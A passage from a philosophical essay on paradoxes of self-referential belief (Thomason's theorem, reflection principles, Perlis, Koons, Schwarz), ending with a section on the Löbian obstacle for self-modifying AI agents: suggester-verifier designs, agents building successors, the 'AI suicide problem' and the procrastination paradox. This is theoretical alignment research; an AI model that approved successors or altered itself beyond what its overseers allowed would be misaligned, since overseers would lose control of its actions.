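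Rieger does not distinguish between these two beliefs when he objects to believed soundness. He uses Smullyan's word "conceited" for an agent that has it, because she believes that she has no false beliefs, whereas he thinks even an ideal agent is fallible and should know it. The objection is fair against the generalization that all one's beliefs are true, but an agent can believe each conditional of the form "if I believe that p, then p" without being committed to that generalization.

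The difference is hard for Jay to maintain if his beliefs are deductively closed, since his book is finite and he knows what is in it, so he could join all its claims with "and". Lissia and Sprenger show that his beliefs contradict each other even if he never joins them in this way. If the book has three claims, C₁, C₂ and C₃, then "at least one of them is false" is equivalent to C₃ → (C₂ → ¬C₁). Jay believes this, and he believes C₃, so by deductive closure he believes C₂ → ¬C₁. He also believes C₂, so he believes ¬C₁, which contradicts his belief in C₁.

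One can respond by denying that strong evidence for each claim is enough for belief, or by giving up closure. Lissia and Sprenger restrict the rules for reasoning with beliefs instead of abandoning them. In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Clarke argues that a satisfactory solution should leave the writer's beliefs consistent, and that "sensitivism", an independently motivated theory of belief, provides one.

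Because an ideal believer has infinitely many beliefs, it can be modest without contradicting itself. Suppose the earlier agent, which trusts itself on every sentence not about belief, also believes that at least one of its beliefs about numbers or trains is false. (Its language then needs a truth predicate for sentences about numbers and trains.) Any contradiction would follow from finitely many of its beliefs, which would include only finitely many conditionals B(φ) → φ. The false belief could always be a sentence that none of those conditionals mentions. So the agent can consistently accept every conditional of this kind and still believe, like Jay in the preface, that at least one of its beliefs is false.

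The restriction to numbers and trains keeps the modest belief from being about itself. Suppose someone believes "at least one of my beliefs is false", where "my beliefs" includes this one. If all their other beliefs were true, this one would be true if and only if it was false. Williams (2021) discusses modest beliefs whose self-reference makes the believer inconsistent.

The preface paradox therefore doesn't count against the premise Thomason uses, which is a single conditional, B(δ) → δ. A simpler reason to withhold belief from this conditional is that, given Q, it is equivalent to δ, which the agent would make false by believing it. The agent should have no opinion on either the conditional or δ.

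### What accepting a theory commits one to

The idea behind Myhill's argument, that accepting a theory commits one to its soundness, also supports believed soundness. Someone who asserts the theorems of Peano arithmetic and then says they have no idea whether those theorems are true seems not to have understood what they were doing. The reflection principles that express this commitment vary in strength.

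| Principle for a theory T | What it asserts | Counterpart for a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Local reflection | Prov(φ) → φ, separately for each sentence φ | If I believe φ, then φ. |
| Uniform reflection | For each formula φ(x): for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n) | For every number n, if I believe that n has this property, it does. |
| Global reflection | Every sentence that T proves is true. | Everything I believe is true. |

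Of the three reflection principles, only global reflection needs a truth predicate. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves the local principle only for sentences it already proves, so a commitment to the principle for all sentences goes beyond what the theory can prove.

In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) derive this commitment from two assumptions that look much weaker. Both concern what a person is committed to by accepting a theory.

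- **Invariance.** If a fast procedure turns every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, and a very weak arithmetic can verify that it does, then whoever accepts T′ has all the commitments of someone who accepts T.
- **Reflection.** If that weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then whoever accepts T is committed to "for every x, φ(x)".

Invariance alone is compatible with having no commitments beyond the theory itself. The reflection assumption alone adds nothing to theories like Peano arithmetic, whose axioms follow a fixed pattern, but the two together yield uniform reflection. For Peano arithmetic and a formula φ(x), the argument is as follows.

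1. For any particular numbers m and n, Peano arithmetic proves "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". If m does code such a proof, then Peano arithmetic proves φ(n). If it does not, a computation shows this.
2. Add all these sentences to the axioms. They were already theorems, and their proofs are easy to find. By invariance, someone who accepts the new list has no commitments that they did not have before.
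3. On the new list, the sentences are axioms for all m and n. By the reflection assumption, the person is committed to the general statement that for all m and n, if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n). This is uniform reflection for φ.

Łełyk and Nicolai also show that the two assumptions don't commit anyone to more than this, since both hold if a person's commitments are exactly the consequences of the theory together with uniform reflection.

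Jay would object to the reflection assumption, since he accepts each of many claims and rejects the generalization that all of them are true. But he checked his claims one at a time, and any of the checks might have gone wrong. A person who accepts Peano arithmetic accepts infinitely many axioms through one description that covers them all, and it is hard to see how they could doubt that all of them are true. The argument is more vulnerable at step 2. The new axioms belong on the list only because Peano arithmetic proves each of them, so a person who accepts them as a single class already relies on the theory's proofs. Anyone who doubts that accepting a theory commits a person to its soundness can raise the same doubt here.

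Some theories become inconsistent when their own reflection principles are added. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves of each number that it has some property and also proves that some number lacks it. This is Jay's position with an infinite book. Like the modest agent above, such a theory need not contradict itself, but uniform reflection can supply the step from "each number" to "all numbers", which produces a contradiction. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026), which holds that a theory of truth should be trusted only if it is compatible with its own soundness, recounts an argument of this kind against FS, a well-known theory of truth in classical logic.

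### Progressions of theories

Suppose a mathematician accepts Peano arithmetic, recognizes that this commits her to its soundness, and adds uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic to her axioms. The resulting theory is stronger and proves, for example, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the formula Prov in the new axioms still refers only to proofs in Peano arithmetic, and she now accepts more than that. By the same reasoning, she is committed to the soundness of the stronger theory. Adding reflection for that theory gives her a third, and so on. After infinitely many steps, she can combine all these theories into one and continue from there.

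Löb's theorem implies that a theory that proved its own soundness would prove every sentence. So each theory in the progression proves the soundness only of the theories before it.

Alan Turing introduced such progressions in 1939, using local reflection. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted a conjecture of Turing's about them but showed that, with uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is a theorem at some stage of a suitable progression that starts from Peano arithmetic and continues into the infinite. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give two new proofs of this result, which they describe as mysterious and often overlooked.

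Feferman's theorem does not show that a mathematician could learn every arithmetical truth just by continuing to trust herself. The difficulty lies in what counts as "suitable". As Pakhomov and colleagues explain, Feferman's proof relies on non-standard definitions of the theories' axioms, and so does Turing's easier proof about progressions that add consistency statements. Roughly, Turing starts with a true sentence that we would like to reach, "every number has property P". He describes one of the theories in such a way that if some number lacked P, the description would fit an inconsistent theory. The next theory includes the statement that the theory so described is consistent, which implies that every number has P. But to know whether she should accept the theory so described, a mathematician must first find out whether every number has P, so she can't learn this truth by following the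 progression.

Global reflection advances in larger steps. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) cites Henryk Kotlarski's result about CT₀[PA], a theory that adds a truth predicate to Peano arithmetic and proves that whatever follows from truths is true. CT₀[PA] proves the same theorems about numbers as Peano arithmetic with uniform reflection added once for each natural number. So for a theory too, the generalization "all theorems are true" is far stronger than the corresponding statements taken one formula at a time. It still doesn't end the progression, because the truth predicate of CT₀[PA] applies only to sentences of arithmetic, which don't include the theory's own axioms about truth.

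### Looking back at oneself

Perlis thinks that all self-knowledge has this form. A reasoner that tries to survey all its beliefs can at best survey the beliefs it had a moment ago, because the result of the survey is a new belief. Introspection therefore produces layers of belief, each about the one before. Theories of belief usually "flatten" these layers into a single set, and in Perlis's view this causes the problem in Thomason's theorem. When the agent judges whether its beliefs are reliable, it may be forming a new belief, and a contradiction can arise if we insist that this belief was in the set all along.

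Our consistency proofs for agents built in stages, where B described the previous stage, partly support this diagnosis. But once such an agent is complete, we can interpret B as true of exactly what the agent now believes, and all its beliefs are true on that interpretation. So an agent can correctly describe its present beliefs if it doesn't claim too much for them. Only an unrestricted endorsement has to be about an earlier stage.

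Perlis nevertheless looks for flattened theories that a reasoner could use, since a single theory is much easier to study than an endless series of them. He wants the reasoner to be able to learn things without having to revise its general beliefs about how it reasons, though it must give up ¬B(φ) if it comes to believe φ. He calls a theory dynamic if such general beliefs survive small additions, and static if they do not.

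His static theory, STAT, extends any suitable consistent theory S that does not mention belief. It defines belief (B) as provability and knowledge as true belief. The unrestricted principle T(φ) ↔ φ is inconsistent, so he uses a weaker one, based on work by Paul Gilmore and Saul Kripke, which replaces "it is not true that φ" with "it is true that not φ" on the right-hand side. The agent of STAT knows that it either knows the cat is on the mat or does not. It believes "δ or not δ", where δ is the diagonal sentence, as it believes every tautology, but STAT does not prove that the agent knows this.

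A variant of Robert Moore's elder brother example shows the weakness of STAT. Moore's reasoner thinks, "If I had an elder brother, I would believe that I did." Perlis reverses this to "If I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one." A person could have excellent grounds for this without having an elder brother or believing that they have one. By Löb's theorem, however, an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of STAT can believe the reversed conditional only if it already believes that it has an elder brother. If we added the conditional as a new axiom, B would no longer describe the agent's beliefs, because the new axiom is not among those listed in B's definition.

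The dynamic theory, DYNA, also starts from a theory S without B. It adds any conditionals we like of the forms φ → B(φ) and B(φ) → φ, as long as φ is in the language of S. The result is consistent, because we can take an interpretation on which S is true and let B be true of exactly those sentences of S's language that are true on it. Then φ and B(φ) always have the same truth value, so all the conditionals are true.

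| | STAT | DYNA |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent notice its beliefs? | Yes, all of them. | It notices the theorems of S, but the theory does not guarantee more. |
| Does it have general beliefs about its own reasoning? | Yes, it believes that its beliefs are closed and introspective. | The theory does not provide any. |
| Can it believe "if I believe that I have an elder brother, I have one"? | Only if it already believes that it has one. | Yes. |

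Perlis wanted a reasoner that has the elder-brother conditional and is also self-transparent in van Fraassen's sense, meaning that it believes B(φ) exactly when it believes φ. He left open which sentences of the forms φ → B(φ), B(φ) → φ and ¬B(φ) such a reasoner can consistently believe. In particular, he asked whether it could believe even one sentence of the form B(φ) → φ without already believing φ.

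The agent built in stages that correctly believes in its own consistency accepts B(φ) → φ for every sentence φ that does not contain B. It is also self-transparent, for the same reason as the agent without believed soundness. We can give it Robert Moore's original conditionals for the same sentences by also making B true, at each stage, of every true sentence that does not contain B. As Perlis foresaw, such an agent cannot have both of STAT's general beliefs about its own reasoning. His problem remains for sentences φ that are themselves about belief, where we know that the agent must give up at least B(δ) → δ.

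## Sentences, propositions and self-reference

Thomason used his theorem to argue against the view that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence, or to something in the mind built like a sentence.

### Beliefs as stored sentences

The best-known version of this view is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis of a language of thought. According to Fodor, the mind works with mental sentences, which have parts and a grammar as English sentences do. Mary believes that the last train leaves at 11:40 if her mind stores a sentence with that meaning in the way distinctive of belief. If she only hopes so, her mind stores the same sentence in a different way. The hypothesis makes it easier to see how thinking could be a physical process, because a mechanism can respond to the shape of a stored sentence. It also explains how someone can believe a sentence without believing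 everything that follows from it. *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge* (Haas 1983) took this approach in artificial intelligence, where a program's beliefs can be the sentences it stores.

*Coarse-grained meanings and impossible worlds* by Schwarz describes a similar view that does not require mental sentences. On this view, to believe an ordinary sentence is, roughly, to be disposed to utter it or agree to it under certain conditions. If John hears Mary say "It is raining", he may acquire the same disposition.

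Thomason's *A note on syntactical treatments of modality* cites Fodor's article "Propositional attitudes" (1978). According to Slater, in *Namely-Riders*, Thomason concluded that theories like Fodor's are inconsistent when fully worked out. His argument comes to this:

1. Believing is a relation between a person and a mental sentence.
2. A precise theory of belief can therefore use a belief predicate that applies to mental sentences, or to their code numbers.
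3. The theory should allow for an ideal believer with positive introspection and believed soundness, like the one KD45 describes.
4. Such a believer can accept Q.
5. By the theorem, it then believes everything.
6. But an ideal believer does not believe everything, so premise 1 is false.

Fodor could object to premise 3 that his theory is about human beings, who are not ideal believers. Thomason (2011) has an answer to this in *Some Limitations to the Psychological Orientation in Semantic Theory*, a companion paper he first circulated in 1979. There he criticizes theories that treat meaning as a matter of *idealized* computation over symbolic structures. Such theories already ignore limits of memory and attention, so their defenders can't dismiss a result about ideal believers just because people are not ideal.

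The companion paper argues that results like Gödel's and Tarski's create difficulties for the whole approach. Tarski's theorem suggests why, since it shows that arithmetic can't express which of its own sentences are true. Arithmetic can express any property of symbolic structures that a computation can decide, so even an idealized computation can't decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is true.

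I don't think the argument from belief refutes the language of thought, though, because we have already constructed minds that consist only of stored sentences. The consistent agent without deductive closure was a list of sentences, and the beliefs of the agents built in stages were sentences too. The theorem excludes only an ideal believer with all the features in premise 3, and there are reasons unrelated to the nature of belief for rejecting one of them, believed soundness for δ.

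Still, KD45 is consistent when belief is an operator. Thomason can say that the features in premise 3 must therefore be compatible, and that if they become incompatible, mental sentences are the cause. To assess this argument, we need to know which theories of belief the theorem affects and why the operator logic remains consistent.

### Anything with a code number

Someone might replace mental sentences with structured propositions. For example, the proposition that London is pretty could be an ordered pair of the city and the property of being pretty. "London is pretty" and the French "Londres est jolie" would both express this pair, which belongs to neither language.

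This does not help. Slater quotes a passage from *Self-reference, Attitudes and Paradox* in which Asher and Kamp (1989) call Thomason's result "a stern warning" to representationalists. They explain there that, with enough arithmetic, one can give code numbers to representations of any such kind. Suppose London has the number 1, being pretty has 2, negation has 3, and a pair of things numbered a and b has 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ. The proposition that London is pretty then has the number 2¹ × 3² = 18. Its negation, the pair of negation and that proposition, has the number 2³ × 3¹⁸ = 3,099,363,912. We can now use arithmetic to describe how these propositions are built, although they are not themselves numbers.

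To apply the theorem, let B(φ) mean "the agent believes the proposition that φ expresses". If a mechanical rule determines which structured proposition a sentence expresses, arithmetic can represent that rule. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence δ equivalent to "the agent does not believe the proposition that δ expresses". Thomason's proof works as before, whether the propositions are made of words, diagrams or patterns of brain activity, and even if several sentences express the same one.

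Asher and Kamp nevertheless tried to build a representational theory of belief, because they thought they had found a similar problem for theories without representations. According to Perlis, the framework in *The knower's paradox and representational theories of attitudes* (Asher and Kamp 1986) preserves deductive closure and positive introspection but gives up negative introspection. This fits our earlier conclusion that negative introspection is the kind to give up.

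### Three possible worlds

Logicians usually show that an operator logic is consistent by describing a model made of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A small model for KD45 needs only three worlds.

| World | Last train | Raining? | Compatible with all of Mary's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:40 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 11:40 | No | Yes |
| 3 (the actual world) | 11:20 | Yes | No |

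Mary believes φ if φ is true at both worlds 1 and 2. So she wrongly believes that the train leaves at 11:40, and she has no opinion on whether it is raining. Her beliefs do not vary from world to world, which means that B(φ) is either true at all three worlds or false at all three. It is now easy to check Thomason's conditions and the axioms of KD45:

- If φ → ψ and φ are true at worlds 1 and 2, so is ψ. This gives deductive closure.
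- φ and ¬φ are never both true at world 1, so Mary's beliefs are consistent.
- If B(φ) is true, it is true at worlds 1 and 2, so Mary believes it. The same holds for ¬B(φ). She therefore has both kinds of introspection.
- At worlds 1 and 2, everything Mary believes is true. So B(φ) → φ is true at both, and she believes it.
- Logical truths and the axioms of Q are true at every world, so she believes them.

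At world 3, "if Mary believes that the train leaves at 11:40, it does" is false, although Mary believes it.

Mary doesn't end up believing everything because the proof requires a sentence δ that is true at exactly the worlds where B(δ) is false, and none of the model's eight sets of worlds can be the set where δ is true. Since B(δ) has the same truth value at every world, δ would have to be true at all worlds or at none. If it were true at all of them, Mary would believe it, so it would have to be false. If it were true at none, she would not believe it, so it would have to be true.

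### The same axioms with a predicate

Grim (1993), in *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, reports as "the current wisdom" that the paradoxes force us to treat notions like necessity as operators. But des Rivières and Levesque's proof that the axioms are consistent for regular sentences shows that using a predicate does not by itself cause inconsistency, although the model of Mary's beliefs might seem to support the operator view.

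We can see why from the model. We translate each operator sentence by applying a belief predicate to the name of a sentence wherever the original applies the operator to the sentence itself. If r is "it is raining", then "Mary believes that she does not believe r" becomes B(⌜¬B(⌜r⌝)⌝). We then make the belief predicate true of exactly the translations of the sentences that Mary believes in the model. A translation is true at the same worlds as the original, so the axioms hold for all translations. They don't cover δ, because δ is not the translation of any operator sentence.

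This approach keeps ordinary first-order logic and treats sentences as the objects of belief. Fodor could accept it, and so could anyone who wants to program an agent with a list of beliefs. Mary even trusts herself more than the agent that is built in stages and believes in its own consistency does. She accepts "if I believe φ, then φ" for regular sentences about her own beliefs as well as for sentences about trains.

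Perlis objects that we need a reason to restrict the axioms to the translations. If some picture of belief makes the axioms plausible, it should make them plausible for all sentences of the language, unless it includes a reason for exceptions. The idea behind Bolander's consistency proof is that a regular sentence never depends on itself for its truth, whereas δ does, and that seems a principled reason to treat δ differently. But restricting the axioms to regular sentences also excludes "everything Mary believes is true", and ordinary people say such things without trouble.

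Mary can write "everything I believe is true" once a truth predicate is added to the language, but the restricted axioms don't imply that she believes it, or that she would notice if she did.

### Operators that can refer to sentences

Perlis attacks the current wisdom from the other side by arguing that operators lose their advantage once the language can describe changes to its own sentences. He adds to a modal language an expression Sub(P, Q, A), where P, Q and A are sentences. It is equivalent to what we get from P by putting Q in place of every A except the last. Now take any simple sentence p and let N be the sentence

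¬Sub(p, p, p).

Sub(N, N, p) is equivalent to the result of replacing every p in N except the last with N. That result is ¬Sub(N, N, p), so Sub(N, N, p) is equivalent to its own negation.

This proof uses no names or predicates, but it also does not involve belief. It is a version of the liar paradox and shows only that no language can contain such an unrestricted way of asserting the results of substitutions.

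Perlis's other theorem is more damaging to the operator view. It starts from S5, a standard operator logic of knowledge with factivity, deductive closure, negative introspection and Rule N, and adds names for sentences and the weakened truth principle that he also uses in STAT. S5 and the truth principle are each consistent, but together they are inconsistent. Let ρ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know that ρ is true". The weakened principle differs from the ordinary one only where "not" stands directly in front of "true". In ρ, "not" stands in front of "know", so ρ is provably equivalent to "ρ is true". By Rule N, the agent knows this equivalence, so "the agent knows that ρ is true" is equivalent to "the agent knows ρ". Therefore ρ is equivalent to "the agent does not know ρ", and Montague's contradiction follows. A referee of Perlis's paper noticed that the proof never uses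 negative introspection.

The argument also applies to belief. Adding names for sentences and the same truth principle to KD45 yields a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not believe this very sentence", with belief now expressed by an operator. Thomason's proof then shows that this version of KD45 is inconsistent too.

So an operator together with a truth predicate can replace a belief predicate. Instead of "Mary believes x", one can write "Mary believes that x is true", where only "is true" applies to the name of a sentence. Halbach's *On the Benefits of a Reduction of Modal Predicates to Modal Operators* discusses reducing modal predicates to operators in general. An advantage of such a reduction is that we no longer need separate solutions to the paradoxes of truth and belief, because any restriction we place on truth also restricts what we can say about belief.

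For example, we can let "true" apply, at each of the three worlds, to exactly those sentences that are true there and don't contain the word "true". Now consider "for every sentence x without the word 'true', if I believe that x is true, then x is true". This holds at world 1, because whatever is true at both worlds 1 and 2 is true at world 1. It holds at world 2 for the same reason, so Mary believes it.

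Mary can therefore state in a single sentence that her beliefs are true, and she can believe that sentence without contradiction. It covers her beliefs about trains, about numbers and even about her own beliefs, as long as they don't contain the word "true", so it doesn't cover itself. This seems to me a minor limitation, and the sentence gives Mary much more than the translated axioms do. Perlis would reply that it is artificial to forbid a reasoner to call its own statements about truth true.

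### Sets of worlds as the objects of belief

In 2013 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argued that the choice between operators and predicates has little to do with the paradoxes. On his view, they arise for properties of sentences and of things like sentences. We can avoid them by taking the objects of belief to be unstructured propositions, namely sets of possible worlds. The proposition that the train leaves at 11:40 is then the set of worlds at which it does.

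Mary's model supports him. We can give it a belief *predicate* that is true of the sets of worlds that contain worlds 1 and 2. "That the train leaves at 11:40" is then a name, and "for every p, if Mary believes p, then p is true" is an ordinary quantified sentence. A proposition is true at a world if it contains that world. None of the eight sets can serve as δ, so this truth predicate needs no restriction. All axioms of KD45 still hold.

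Mary also believes, without any restriction, that everything she believes is true. The sets she believes are those that contain both world 1 and world 2, so the only worlds in all of them are 1 and 2. "Everything Mary believes is true" is therefore the set of worlds 1 and 2. Since she believes this proposition too, it applies to itself, but no contradiction follows.

But worlds 1 and 2 are also the worlds at which the train leaves at 11:40. In this small model, the belief that all her beliefs are true *is* the belief that the train leaves at 11:40. The two could differ in a larger model, but propositions true at all the same worlds are identical in every model. Every truth of arithmetic is true at all worlds, so anyone who believes that 0 = 0 thereby believes the answer to every arithmetical question. By contrast, the ideal believer in Thomason's theorem was committed only to what follows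 from its axioms. Fodor's mental sentences were supposed to explain how people can believe one mathematical truth and not another, which is impossible if propositions are sets of worlds.

The paradoxes also return when we can state in the language which propositions its sentences express. In *Paradoxes for "expresses the proposition"*, Schwarz considers the sentence E, "E expresses the empty set". If E were true, the set it expresses would contain the actual world and so would not be empty. Hence E is not true. The same argument applies at every world, so E is not true at any world. But then E expresses the empty set, so E is true after all.

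Asher and Kamp's objection to theories without representations rests on a similar construction. Slater replies that the objection assumes each sentence expresses exactly one proposition, which he denies. He relies on an example that the logicians R. L. Goodstein and Arthur Prior discussed in the 1950s. Suppose someone says that everything they say is false. If that were true, it would be false, since it is one of the things they say. So it is false, and something else they say must be true. This puzzled Prior at first, because it seemed to imply that a book stating that everything stated in it is false must contain a second sentence. Slater's solution is that the book must state a second thing but doesn't need a second sentence, because one sentence may mean more than one thing.

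This avoids the contradiction, but Slater admits that sometimes nobody can say what the other thing is. A meaning that no one can specify explains little about what a speaker said or what a listener should believe. The puzzle also remains if propositions are sets of worlds, since no possible world can contain a person who says only that everything they say is false, and it is odd that logic should prevent this. In *Propositions and Paradoxes*, a dissertation that Thomason supervised, Tucker complains that most of the paradoxes about propositions as objects of attitudes have been "sorely neglected".

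The more usual response to E is that a language cannot fully express its own relation of expressing, just as it cannot fully express its own truth. This limits what Mary can know about herself. Say that she *accepts* a sentence if it is true at worlds 1 and 2, and suppose her language has a word for accepting that describes her correctly at both worlds. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence is equivalent to "Mary does not accept this sentence". If she accepts it, it is true at world 1. But the word correctly describes her there as accepting it, so the sentence is also false there. If she doesn't accept it, it is true at both worlds, so she does accept it. Either way there is a contradiction, so the word must misdescribe her at world 1 or world 2. Mary must therefore be mistaken or unsure about which sentences she accepts, even though she can know exactly which propositions she believes.

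Schwarz's proposal moves the failure of self-knowledge from beliefs to the sentences that express them, which may be a good place for it. It also suggests a position for Fodor, who sometimes describes belief as a relation to a proposition through a mental sentence that means it. The ideal believer would then have full introspection and believed soundness for propositions but not for its mental sentences. People cannot directly observe their mental sentences anyway, if they have any. Slater objects that this version brings back propositions without form, which Fodor considered unsuitable for a science of the mind.

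### When "believes" changes its meaning

Robert Koons rejects both Thomason's conclusion and the move to sets of worlds. In his book chapter *Applying the context-sensitive solutions to doxic paradox* (1992), he writes that sets of worlds would prevent the circularity behind the paradoxes, but that this is "neither necessary nor desirable".

In *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality* (1992), Koons argues that similar paradoxes arise in game theory, the study of how rational agents choose when the outcome depends on others. The book's introduction adapts an example from the logician Haim Gaifman. Rowena offers Columna a choice between box A, which is empty, and box B, which contains $100. She also promises a $1,000 bonus if Columna chooses irrationally. Both are ideal reasoners, Rowena always keeps her promises, and both know all this. If taking box A is irrational, it brings Columna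 $1,000 instead of $100, so it is the rational choice. If it is not irrational, it brings her nothing when she could have had $100, so it is irrational.

Columna's problem is about boxes and money, and it doesn't seem to matter whether her beliefs are relations to sentences. Koons's dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), also constructs a paradox in a logic with operators. In the book's *Conclusion* he infers that the paradoxes are no reason to deny that beliefs have the structure of sentences. If he is right that the paradoxes arise on every account of what we believe, Thomason's argument loses its main support. He had argued similarly about mutual belief, where people believe something, believe that the others believe it, and so on. Koons (1989) gives a representational account of mutual belief and argues that the knower paradox, which arises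 in the account, is not a defect of it.

Koons's own solution builds on work by Charles Parsons, Tyler Burge, Gaifman, and Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy on the liar paradox. It treats words like "true" and "believes" as dependent on context, somewhat as "here" and "now" are. As the abstract of *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* notes, Montague's theorem is about a single predicate whose meaning does not depend on context, and Koons drops this assumption.

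To see how this could affect Thomason's proof, let B₀ be what "believes" means when the agent starts to reason, and let δ be a sentence equivalent to ¬B₀(δ). The agent concludes ¬B₀(δ), and therefore δ. It then notices that it believes δ, but its reasoning has changed the context, so "believes" now has a wider meaning, B₁. The agent has noticed B₁(δ), which does not contradict ¬B₀(δ). If it then considers a new sentence equivalent to ¬B₁ of itself, the meaning widens again, to B₂, and there is still no contradiction.

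Koons treats the changing interpretation of B, which was only a device in the consistency proofs for agents built in stages, as part of the meaning of the belief predicate. This lets him keep sentences as objects of belief, the generality of a predicate, and a computational theory of the mind.

Koons acknowledges the drawback that no thought can be about everything. An agent can say "everything I believe is true", but the meaning of "believe" depends on the context, so the statement leaves out beliefs that are included only in a later context. Koons thinks that schematic statements partly overcome this limit. An agent might be prepared to assert "what I believe is true" in whatever context it finds itself, without ever asserting one sentence about all contexts. The agent must not be able to assert such a sentence, because "there is no context in which I believe this sentence" would bring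 the paradox back.

It is also doubtful that "believes" works like "here". If Mary says "it is raining here" in Vienna and again in Prague, she knows that she has made two different claims. If she says "I don't believe that" twice during an argument, she will think that she has repeated herself or changed her mind. Koons gives a detailed account of how context fixes the meaning of paradoxical statements, but an agent that follows it has to accept that its word for its own beliefs changed meaning halfway through its reasoning without it noticing.

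## An agent that must rely on its own later reasoning

A philosopher can answer Thomason by denying that beliefs are attitudes to sentences. A computer program that acts on formal proofs doesn't have this option, because sentences it has proved are all it has to go on. If its plans depend on what it will prove later, it also needs a reason to think that those later conclusions will be true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that Löb's theorem stands in the way. (An agent "tiles" if it builds successors like itself, as a pattern repeats across a tiled floor.)

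### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program sets the signals on a railway. One of its components suggests settings that keep the trains moving, and supplies with each one a proof in a theory T that the setting is safe, meaning that it will never lead to a collision. The program checks the proof, uses the setting if the proof is valid, and otherwise turns every signal red. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this design a suggester-verifier architecture. With this design, nobody needs to trust the component that makes the suggestions, even if it is very capable and poorly understood.

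The designers can argue that the program is safe without predicting any of its settings. Red signals are safe, and T proves that any other setting the program uses is safe. Since the designers believe what T proves, they conclude that the program will never cause a collision.

Now the program considers replacing itself with a successor that searches faster but follows the same rule. It would like to reuse the designers' argument. It can prove that if the successor uses a setting s other than red, then T proves that s is safe. To conclude that s *is* safe, it needs the conditional

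Prov(s is safe) → s is safe

for every setting s that the successor might use. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if it already proves that s is safe. So T would have to prove in advance that all settings are safe, including those that send two trains toward each other on one track. This is the Löbian obstacle. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the suggester must prove that its suggestion does at least as well as a fallback policy, so T would have to prove that the fallback is the worst policy of all.

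The program wouldn't need the conditional if it could predict what the successor will do in every situation, but then it would already be as good as the successor at finding settings. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want an agent to be able to approve a successor whose actions it can't foresee. They call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict the behavior of something smarter than oneself.

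Fallenstein and Soares take up the principle in a later paper, also called *Vingean Reflection*. According to *New report* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the paper is about making sure an agent reasons reliably about its future versions. It gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. The programmers could not have predicted its moves without being world-class players themselves, but they knew from its code that it was trying to win.

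The program faces the obstacle even if it never replaces itself, because leaving itself switched on is also an action with consequences it can't foresee. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, calls this the "AI suicide problem". Most agents that reason by proof and have a strict safety rule would choose to destroy themselves, since they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

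The agent built in stages, which correctly believes in its own consistency, does not give the signal program a way out. That agent accepts B(φ) → φ for every sentence φ that is not about belief, which would cover trains and signals, but it can do this only because it does not fully know how it reasons. The signal program, by contrast, can read its successor's code, and T proves the general facts about proofs in T that lead to Löb's theorem.

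### Three generations

The program can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus uniform reflection for T₀, that is, for each formula φ(x), the axiom "for every number n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Let T₂ be T₁ plus uniform reflection for T₁. Consider three machines. Building a machine counts as an action, and an action is safe if it never results in a collision.

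| Machine | Acts on proofs in | What it can prove about a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | If T₁ proves that an action is safe, it is safe. |
| Second | T₁ | If T₀ proves that an action is safe, it is safe. |
| Third | T₀ | Nothing of this kind about a successor that also uses T₀ |

The first machine verifies from the second machine's design that the second takes an action only if T₁ proves the action safe. T₂ proves that all such actions are safe, including building the third machine. So the first machine can build the second without knowing what the second will do, and the second can build the third for the same reason. The third machine could still build one that uses only finitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic, because Peano arithmetic proves uniform reflection for any finite set of its own axioms. But each machine can prove less than the one that built it, although successors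 were meant to improve on their predecessors.

Fallenstein and Soares start from ZFC, the standard theory of sets, and go up seven steps to T₇. An agent that uses T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. A machine could instead use T_ω, which combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and proves uniform reflection for each Tₙ. But when the machine builds a successor, it has to choose a particular n, and from then on only n more steps remain.

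### A chain that never ends

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe an infinite series of theories, each of which proves that the next one is sound. People in the field call it Marcello's waterfall, after Herreshoff. It lets machines build successors forever, but it has a different defect, the procrastination paradox.

Suppose a machine's only goal is that someone press a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or leave that to its successor, which will face the same choice. The machine reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that waiting again still leads to someone pressing it. The machine believes that whatever its successor proves is true, so it concludes that someone will press the button in either case and that it may wait. Every later machine reasons in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

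Each machine in this chain has proved that somebody will press the button, which is false. So if each theory in an endless chain proves the next one sound about everything, the theories cannot all be sound. By contrast, a machine that uses ZFC and cannot prove that its successor's conclusions are true will press the button itself. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring this paradox back. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same dilemma, in which an agent needs some trust in its successors, but the strongest ways to provide it lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

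Fallenstein and Soares report a result that avoids both problems by restricting what one theory proves about the next. There is an infinite series of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is sound for statements of the form "for every number n, φ(n)", where a computation can check each φ(n).

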